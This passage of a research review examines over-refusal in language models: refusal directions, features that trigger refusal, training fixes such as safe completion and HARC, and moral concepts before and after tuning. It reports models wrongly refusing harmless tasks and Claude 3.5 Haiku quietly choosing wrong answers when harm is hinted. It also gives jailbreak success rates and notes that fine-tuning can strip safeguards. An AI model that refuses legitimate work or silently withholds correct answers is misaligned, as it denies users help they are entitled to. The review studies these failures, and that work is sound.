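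To see how the prompts were grouped, Maskey and colleagues used the silhouette score. If a prompt lies at an average distance $a$ from the others in its own group and $b$ from those in the nearest other group, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

When the researchers grouped prompts by task, the average score at layer 12 was 0.45, which is the score of a prompt with $a = 3$ and $b = 5.5$. When they grouped the prompts within each task by whether the model refused or answered, the score peaked at only 0.17, in a later layer, which corresponds to $a = 3$ and $b = 3.6$. A wrongly refused translation therefore lies among the translations that the model carried out, a short distance from their centre, rather than with the harmful requests.

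This counts against a merged harm concept, which should have put wrongly refused requests close to harmful ones regardless of the task. But the evidence is less decisive because the prompts name their tasks in nearly identical words. Most of an activation may describe the task, with only a small part determining whether the model refuses. That part could still be the same for every refusal.

The cosine of 0.41 is also hard to interpret. The two directions share a baseline, which would give even unrelated directions a cosine of 0.5 under the simple assumptions described earlier. The over-refusal direction also contains some of the difference between tasks, because all 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, while 74 of the 157 answered prompts came from the cipher and document tasks. When Maskey and colleagues extended the study to 12 tasks, the cosine for the same model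 was 0.67.

A probe on the first layer could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly. Maskey and colleagues caution that this may reflect differences between the datasets, because the harmful instructions use different vocabulary and come from a different source. A model has done very little processing by its first layer, so their explanation is probably right.

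The larger set of tasks produced a result that doesn't depend on geometry. Llama wrongly refused 36.7% of translations, 27.7% of sentiment judgements and 24.0% of requests to pick out keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label each word's part of speech. Listing keywords is no more dangerous than labelling parts of speech, and if alarming words were enough to trigger refusal, both tasks should have triggered it. The keyword task used a larger set of texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the task changes how the model treats the words. Finding keywords requires the model to work out what a passage is about, which may be why it refuses more often.

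### Correcting over-refusal

Maskey and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce over-refusal: removing the single direction for harmful refusals and applying a correction that depended on the task.

| | Before | Removing one direction | Task-specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks wrongly refused | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests refused | 65% | 20% | 30% |

After the general direction was removed, 45% of the over-refusals remained, compared with 31% of the refusals of harmful requests. If over-refusals were only borderline cases that triggered the same signal, removing it should have eliminated them at least as completely. Some of them evidently depend on something else, and the success of the task-specific correction suggests that this varies with the task. Misleading cues therefore explain the results better than a low refusal threshold does, although the samples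 are small and each figure comes from a single run. The task-specific correction also had a serious drawback, because it more than halved the refusals of harmful requests.

No single component seems to be responsible for over-refusal. The researchers tested individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, by replacing a head's output in a refused prompt with its output from an answered one. Even the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals.

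These results can be consistent with those of Joad and colleagues, who found that directions from 11 kinds of refusal all acted much like one control. A difference in means includes everything that distinguishes refused prompts from answered ones, and only part of it has to affect refusal. Suppose that the first number in an activation controls refusal and the other two represent translation and sentiment analysis. The over-refusal directions might be (2, 3, 0) for translation and (2, 0, 3) for sentiment analysis. Adding either one raises the first number and makes the model refuse, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.31, which could be mistaken for evidence of different mechanisms.

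In this picture, many signals trigger refusal through one general direction, and any of them can make the model refuse a harmless request. Removing that direction weakens every refusal, while correcting an earlier signal can be more selective. Some task-specific signals might also trigger refusal without the general direction, or restore it in later layers, which would explain why removing it left so many over-refusals.

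The conflict is also smaller in other models. For each kind of refusal, Maskey and colleagues measured how much of the set of task directions a single best direction could capture:

| Model | Over-refusals | Harmful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

In Qwen and Gemma, a single direction describes over-refusals almost as well as it describes refusals of harmful requests. In Gemma, the directions for the two kinds of refusal are also nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe their finding about over-refusal as established for Llama and weaker in the other models. A misplaced threshold on one scale shared by both kinds of refusal remains a plausible explanation for over-refusal, especially in Gemma.

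### Features that lead to refusal

If misleading cues cause over-refusal, specific harm concepts should push harmless requests towards refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looked for these concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoder features from layer 5 and the refusal direction from layer 15.

Let $s$ be the strength of the refusal signal at layer 15, just before the reply, and let $x_t$ be the activation for token $t$ at layer 5. The gradient $\partial s / \partial x_t$ is the direction in which a small change to $x_t$ would raise $s$ fastest. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its score is

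$$\sum_t d_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}$$

A high score means making the feature slightly more active throughout the prompt would strengthen refusal. The researchers scored every feature on three harmless requests they had written to lie close to the boundary, then added some of the highest-scoring features to the prompt's activations to see whether the model refused.

| Request | Some of the highest-scoring features | Reason for refusing after one was added |
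|---|---|---|
| Develop a strategy for hugging a person | sexual content; sexual violence; domination | sexual content: it won't generate sexually explicit material |
| Run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium | death; infectious disease; apocalypse | infectious disease: the pathogen could be dangerous |
| Get a client to pay for a service | danger; scams; concealment | scams: it won't explain how to scam people |

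Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal signal for the hugging request. The most negative scores for that request included those of features for social gestures, farewells and greetings, all innocent readings of a hug. How the model interprets an ambiguous request therefore seems to affect whether it refuses.

The lists of the five highest-scoring features for the three requests had no feature in common. If these harms had already merged at layer 5, we would expect the same general feature to appear near the top of every list. We would expect specific features near the wide end of the funnel that Lindsey and colleagues describe.

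The experiment shows one way over-refusal could happen, but it doesn't show that real over-refusals happen this way. Gemma answered all three requests until the researchers intervened. The score measures what would happen if the "sexual content" feature became more active, and a feature can score high without being active on the prompt. Three handwritten prompts are also a very small sample, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary. The natural next step is to find which harm features are active on harmless requests that a model does refuse, and check whether suppressing those features makes the model answer. The researchers expect their method to work less well on such prompts, because the refusal signal may already be close to its maximum.

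The reasons given in the refusals are weaker evidence than the scores, because a model can begin to refuse and then write whatever justification suits the topic. For instance, Gemma also mentioned fraud when the researchers added the general refusal direction to the payment request without the scam feature. With the scam feature, however, Gemma answered as if the user had asked how to scam someone.

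Merged mechanisms can still cause some over-refusal. For example, the Llama model pruned by Orgad and colleagues refused ordinary financial questions. But they had deliberately damaged that model, so this is weak evidence about what usually causes over-refusal.

### Training against false refusals

A successful fix for over-refusal can also provide evidence about its cause. The simplest fix is to reward a model for answering. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses two separate models to score answers to harmless prompts, one for helpfulness and one for refusal, and averages the two scores to get the reward. The refusal scale has five points, from a direct answer to a shutdown that rejects even safe related requests. Such a reward could work by raising the threshold for refusal or by teaching the model to better distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.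 Only tests on harmful requests can show which, because a higher threshold would also make the model answer more of them.

Liu and colleagues instead blame repetitive refusals in the training data. They compared the answers in three safety datasets with those in ordinary instruction data. In the most repetitive safety dataset, word entropy, a measure of variety, was 9.18, compared with 12.05 for ordinary answers. In bits, these values are equivalent to choosing evenly from about 580 words and about 4,200 words. Only 4.8% of the dataset's two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% for ordinary answers. The other two safety datasets were less repetitive.

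They then trained a small Llama model on mixtures with different proportions of safety data. They report false-refusal rates on XSTest of 63% with no safety data, 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data. False refusals rose with the share of safety data, but the 63% rate without any must have another cause. The experiment changed the number of harmful prompts along with the number of stock replies, so it can't show that repeating those replies caused the increase.

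Their remedy is an extra term in the training objective called variance concentration loss. For a batch of activations from the middle layers, let $\sigma_j^2$ be the amount of variance along the $j$th principal direction, in order of size. The loss is the share along the first $k$ directions, with a minus sign:

$$L_{\text{VCL}} = -\,\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}$$

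where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues multiply this by a constant and add it to the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

The table compares the model with and without the extra term. Higher is better in every row, and the first three rows measure how well the model avoids false refusals.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| OR-Bench (hard prompts) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
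| OKTest | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Safety: HarmBench | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Safety: JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| General knowledge: MMLU | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The model became both safer and less prone to false refusals, so the extra term did more than raise the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar improvement in both when they added written reasoning to the fine-tuning of their Gemma model. Even a model with one billion weights can evidently learn to tell many harmless requests from the harmful ones they resemble, so safety training doesn't have to cause over-refusal.

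It's harder to tell what the success implies about merging, because Liu and colleagues describe the loss in two opposite ways. In the abstract, they say it penalises concentrating variance in a few directions. If so, its success would support the idea that safety training causes false refusals by compressing activations. But the formula has a minus sign, so minimising the loss concentrates variance further, which is also how they describe it in the main text. If the formula is right, more compression came with fewer false refusals, the opposite of what the merging explanation predicts.

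A possible explanation is that the amount of compression matters less than which prompts share the leading directions. Liu and colleagues originally wanted to align the leading directions for safety prompts with those for ordinary prompts, and adopted this loss as a simpler substitute. A model that uses the same directions for both kinds of prompt might more easily recognize a question about killing a process as ordinary programming. They could test this by training a second model with the sign of the loss reversed, then measuring how far apart each model's activations are for harmful requests and harmless lookalikes.

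## Telling harms apart in judgement and in graded answers

A model could answer every harmless question about Python processes and still treat all harmful requests alike. To respond differently to different harms, it has to recognise what kind of harm a request involves, judge how serious the harm is, and give an answer that suits both. For example, a general question about how car thieves work needs a different reply from a request for help stealing a particular car.

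### Naming the kind of harm

The most direct evidence would be confusion matrices for a chat model before and after safety fine-tuning. A confusion matrix counts how often a model gives each label to examples from each category. Such comparisons are hard to find. Most published matrices describe guard models, which developers train specifically to label unsafe text.

Guard models can identify types of harm fairly well, though they tend to confuse similar ones. *Aegis2.0* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 94%, but some of its scoring accepted any label from the same broad theme as the correct one. In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), a classifier for harmful Arabic text most often confused self-harm with harm to others, since both can involve injuries and weapons. It made only eight mistakes on 657 examples of adult content.

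Some confusion between harms comes from how the categories are defined. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) found that models from four architectural families, across a hundredfold range of sizes, failed to recognise a category called harmful advice. They usually labelled the advice as safe or as the illegal act it concerned. The paper attributes this failure to the taxonomy, because giving advice is a way of contributing to a harm rather than a separate kind of harm.

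*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a more demanding test with 52 categories that don't overlap. The model has to say whether a text fits a given category. The counterexamples come from closely related categories, so a model that could only detect unsafe text in general would fail.

Guard models learn from labelled examples of each harm, so their success at telling harms apart shows only that the text contains enough information to separate the categories. To test whether safety fine-tuning merges harms, researchers could give the Shieldstral questions to a base model and its safety-tuned version, with a few worked examples so that the base model can do the task.

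### Moral concepts before and after tuning

Studies of moral concepts come closer to the comparison we need. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used short scenarios to build directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then measured how well each direction separated Reddit posts about that concern from a baseline of ordinary social norms.

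All five directions worked in every base model, so the models had these concepts before tuning. Tuning had different effects in different models. Separation for care rose by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, and separation for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell for all five concerns, by 0.09 to 0.34.

The Qwen result is some evidence that tuning can blur moral concepts, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. Yu and colleagues compared both versions at the layer where the base model did best, which puts the tuned model at a disadvantage if its concepts are clearest at another layer. They also compared each concern with social norms rather than the other four, so cruelty could have become harder to distinguish from rudeness but not from disloyalty.

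Li, Teng and Wang are more pessimistic in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*. They found that 23 models often failed to separate even opposed moral categories, regardless of size or stage of alignment. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues, because one direction in a model's activations can identify a concept even when the activations mostly reflect other things, such as the setting of a story. If the problem exists at every stage, safety training is unlikely to be its main cause.

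Tuning can also make a model's verdicts depend on a distinction that didn't affect them before. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared a pretrained model with its tuned version. Both contained information about how a prompt framed a moral event, but this information affected only the tuned model's verdict. This isn't always an improvement, because a model's verdict on an event usually shouldn't depend on how someone describes it.

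Models may be worse at naming moral concerns in words than at separating them in their activations. In *MM-MoralBench* (2024), models that process both images and text often mislabelled other kinds of moral violation as violations of care or fairness. Those models are now old, and the test didn't include their base versions.

### Ranking harms by severity

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to choose the worse of two moral violations. The violations covered seven concerns, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. If it doesn't, no ranking of severity can explain its choices. Each model made 12 sets of choices, at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders.

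In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would almost never do this. Seven concerns make 21 pairs, so the proportion of possible patterns that form a ranking is only

$$\frac{7!}{2^{21}} = \frac{5{,}040}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.24\%$$

However, only eight sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to give the preferred choice a probability of at least 90% for every pair. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight.

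The rankings were also unstable. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or changed which choices did not fit a ranking, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the swap and second mildest after it.

If the concerns always appear in the same order, a model that favours whichever comes first will seem to rank them with perfect consistency, but swapping the order will reverse its ranking. Averaging can hide this preference for position. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices and found that four of the five models had similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest, but they call this apparent agreement an artefact. The models had to answer immediately, so they might be more consistent if they could reason first.

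Models seem to judge very serious harms more consistently. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) varied the user's role, such as judge or debt collector, and asked two models to rate how wrong various acts were. Ratings for killing and causing pain stayed harsh, while ratings for breaking the law varied much more. A model may therefore reliably rate killing as worse than a minor offence but have no stable order for harms of similar severity, such as some cases of fraud and privacy violation.

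Human ratings are an imperfect standard for this ability. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had rated, and found that more capable models differed more from the human ratings. Those models could still have ranked the scenarios consistently, but in a different order. These severity studies tested chat models without comparing them with their base versions, so we can't tell whether tuning made the rankings more or less stable.

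### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model could judge harms well without using those judgements to decide how to answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in Olmo 3, using pairs of matched requests that should receive opposite moral judgements. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the difference in activations from one request to the other, then measured how much the model's signals for judgement and refusal changed.

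The table shows the effect of copying only the part of the difference along a given number of moral directions, as a share of the effect of copying the whole difference.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single, general direction for harm had an effect of 33% on refusal, at least as large as the effect of copying 16 moral directions. This suggests that Olmo's refusals use much less moral information than its judgements do. But the evidence comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and a 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

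In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the full effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to use moral information broadly. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but lowered Olmo's only from 75% to 73%. How much refusal depends on moral distinctions therefore seems to vary between models. Llama's apparent reliance on many moral directions counts against the idea that safety training always reduces them to a single warning.

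Olmo's refusals were also poorly matched to severity. At four increasing levels of severity, it refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of requests with harmful intent.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a refusal mechanism can stop the model from using a correct answer that it still represents. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 129 questions with two possible answers and reported the results in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. The model got every question right. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, while the base model still scored 100%.

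The researchers considered three explanations. The harmful statement might have changed which answer the model represented as true. The model might have selected the right answer and reversed it just before answering. Or something might have prevented it from selecting the right answer.

A feature that marks correct answers helped rule out the first explanation. It was less active when the user stated a harmful aim, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one.

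Attention heads helped distinguish the other two. A head scores earlier tokens and copies information mainly from those with high scores. The score depends on query features at the current token and key features at the earlier one. Some of Claude's heads usually select the right answer because a query feature for needing an answer matches the key feature for a correct one. When the aim was harmful, these heads often attended more to the wrong answer, so the problem arose before any last-moment reversal.

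The main cause was a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect". In other text, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Here, it interacted with features that detect harm and lowered the attention scores of the answers where those features were active.

This could make the model choose the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer usually has an attention score of 4 and the wrong one 2. The correct answer would help the user carry out the plan, so the harm features respond to it more strongly, lowering its score by 3 and the wrong answer's by 0.5. The scores are now 1 and 1.5, so the head copies the wrong answer.

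Goel and colleagues found that the interaction between the refusal and harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacted with the feature for correct answers. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well.

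Harm detection seems to be more distributed than refusal. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer didn't reliably restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but this required intervening at earlier layers and at more layers. Several harm signals may therefore feed the one refusal feature. The researchers caution that their features don't capture everything that interacts with it.

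They also looked for the same mechanism in other situations and found that the refusal feature interacted similarly with a feature for medical symptoms. Users often list symptoms when they want a diagnosis, and the model then usually suggests seeing a doctor. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. The replies suited their subjects even though they seem to share part of a mechanism, so a shared mechanism doesn't always make a model treat different cases alike.

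The two-choice format makes the behaviour worse. In an ordinary conversation, the model can offer a safe alternative, but here the only alternative is a wrong answer. A user cannot tell that the model is withholding anything.

The score of 48.1% is close to what guessing would produce. If the model were deliberately withholding correct answers, we would expect it to be wrong nearly every time, so interference seems a better explanation. But the model could also average near 50% by consistently getting some questions right and others wrong.

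The base model's perfect score shows that later training introduced the behaviour. Goel and colleagues leave open whether that training created the mechanism or extended one the base model already had. The comparison also does not separate the effects of safety data from those of the rest of the model's tuning.

### Rewarding partial answers

A model that can only refuse or comply has no good response to many dual-use requests. Yuan and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's o3, which learned to do one or the other. They asked it for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition in two ways. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering problem, but gave a stock apology to the blunter version.

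Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the user. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward mentioned in the first section, helpfulness times safety. Hypothetical scores for a dual-use request show the effect:

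| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A reward for correct refusals would give the stock refusal full marks if the request counted as harmful. Under the reward used here, the general explanation scores highest. A refusal can also earn a high reward if it explains the problem well and offers something useful, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help.

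OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, making the main test whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Under the new policy, a model may describe common tactics of car thieves in general terms, but if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, it should decline to give even general help. Users in the harm-pressure study also announced harmful plans, but the model in that study had no option to decline openly.

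Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two experimental models that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and had little effect on safety for benign and malicious ones. The safe answers also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. The helpfulness averages leave out unsafe answers, so they don't cover exactly the same prompts for both models. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use requests and by ten on malicious ones.

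The results also varied by category. In the controlled comparison, safety improved most for dual-use requests about illicit behaviour and malicious requests involving hate, but fell slightly for malicious requests about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 was safer than o3 in all four categories: illicit behaviour, hate, erotic content and sensitive information. Most of the dual-use prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so the study provides much less evidence about dual-use requests on other topics, such as privacy.

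Yuan and colleagues also tested models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, where harmless research questions can resemble dangerous ones. In the controlled comparison, the models were about equally safe, but safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point. An automated grader rated the potential harm of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3's.

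Automated severity grades may be unreliable. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared a GPT-5 grader's labels with human labels. People agreed with only 23% of the harms the grader flagged in responses, and it missed about half of the harms they found. Yuan and colleagues' grader had different instructions, so these error rates may not apply to it.

Human reviewers also favoured safe completion. Yuan and colleagues asked reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-training answer more helpful 30% of the time.

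Hu and colleagues also compared the severity of each answer with that of its prompt. They sent 1,250 prompts covering hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. For harmful prompts, 89.3% of answers were less severe than the prompt. Across all prompts, only 2.3% of answers were off-topic or generic refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) likewise found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals than their predecessors.

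The models didn't handle every harm in the same way. They responded to sexual prompts with sexual content that counted as harmful 24.9% of the time, while the equivalent figure for the other categories was between 7% and 11%. But developers may permit more sexual content than hate speech, which would produce this pattern even if the models' concepts of the harms were very crude.

### Do graded answers restore distinctions?

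Safe completion clearly widens the range of a model's answers, but it's less clear whether it makes the model better at distinguishing harms. A model with a single measure of risk could answer fully when the risk is low, give generalities when it's moderate and decline when it's high. Its answers would be graded, but it would still treat two very different harms alike if they carried the same risk.

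The training gives the model some incentive to distinguish harms, because each category has its own rules and an alternative is only helpful if it suits the request. In reply to the firework request, GPT-5 mentioned the relevant fire-safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers. However, it could have chosen this reply using its knowledge of fireworks, without a separate concept of the harm involved.

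The two experimental models are well suited to testing this because only their safety training differs. Researchers could give both models requests that involve different kinds of harm but match in severity, then train probes to identify the kind of harm from each model's activations just before it replies. If the probes worked better on the safe-completion model, safe-completion training probably sharpened the model's distinctions between harms. If they worked equally well on both, the training probably taught the model to make better use of distinctions it already had.

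Equal performance seems more likely, because tuned models already keep much information about different harms. They can often explain what is wrong with a request even after removal of the weights that help them produce harmful text.

Developers' written guidance has also moved towards reasons and judgement. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude explains why the model should act in certain ways, while keeping some firm rules. OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, leaves more to their judgement in cases that instructions don't cover. Whether either document affects how models represent harms is a separate empirical question.

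### Tying recognition of harm to refusal

*HARC* takes almost the opposite approach to safe completion. Its aim is to make a model refuse whenever it recognises harm, even if a jailbreak has weakened the usual refusal signal. Let $p_h$ be the cosine between a prompt's activation and the harmfulness direction, $p_r$ the corresponding cosine for refusal, and $m$ a target value. The training losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

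$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\,m-p_h)+\max(0,\,m-p_r)$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\,p_h)+\max(0,\,p_r)$$

Both signals therefore rise above $m$ for harmful prompts and fall to zero or below for harmless ones. HARC applies similar losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model sometimes detects harm only after it starts writing. It also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts with replies such as "I'm sorry".

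These losses do not allow for a middle category. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a dual-use request scores 0.2 on both signals. The loss is 0.6 if the training data label the request harmful and 0.4 if they label it harmless, so training pushes its scores up or down depending on the label.

The table compares HARC with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The last two columns show how often the models refused harmless requests in two over-refusal tests.

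| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Refused on XSTest | Refused on CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Both models became much harder to jailbreak, and over-refusal fell in three of the four comparisons with the original models. Tying harmfulness more closely to refusal therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at recognising harmless requests. But HARC uses one harmfulness direction for all harms and trains towards refusal for all of them, so it does little to teach the model to respond differently to fraud and hate speech. The tests didn't measure how well the models' refusals suited the harm, or how the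 models handled dual-use requests.

HARC also depends on the model first detecting some harm. Jailbreaks that hid requests in computer code still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Someone with access to the weights could undo the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

The trade-off is between reliable refusal and useful partial answers. HARC makes disguised requests less likely to get a harmful answer, but it teaches the model only to comply or refuse. Safe completion can help a legitimate user with part of a dual-use request, but the model has to judge how much detail is safe. A patient attacker might collect small pieces of a dangerous answer over several conversations. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the two studies used different models and tests.

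Researchers may be able to combine the approaches. HARC's training could replace its standard refusals with safe alternatives suited to each harm, and use general answers for dual-use requests. The losses would also need an intermediate target for dual-use requests, so that training no longer pushed them to either extreme. Researchers could then compare this version with the original on jailbreaks and dual-use requests.
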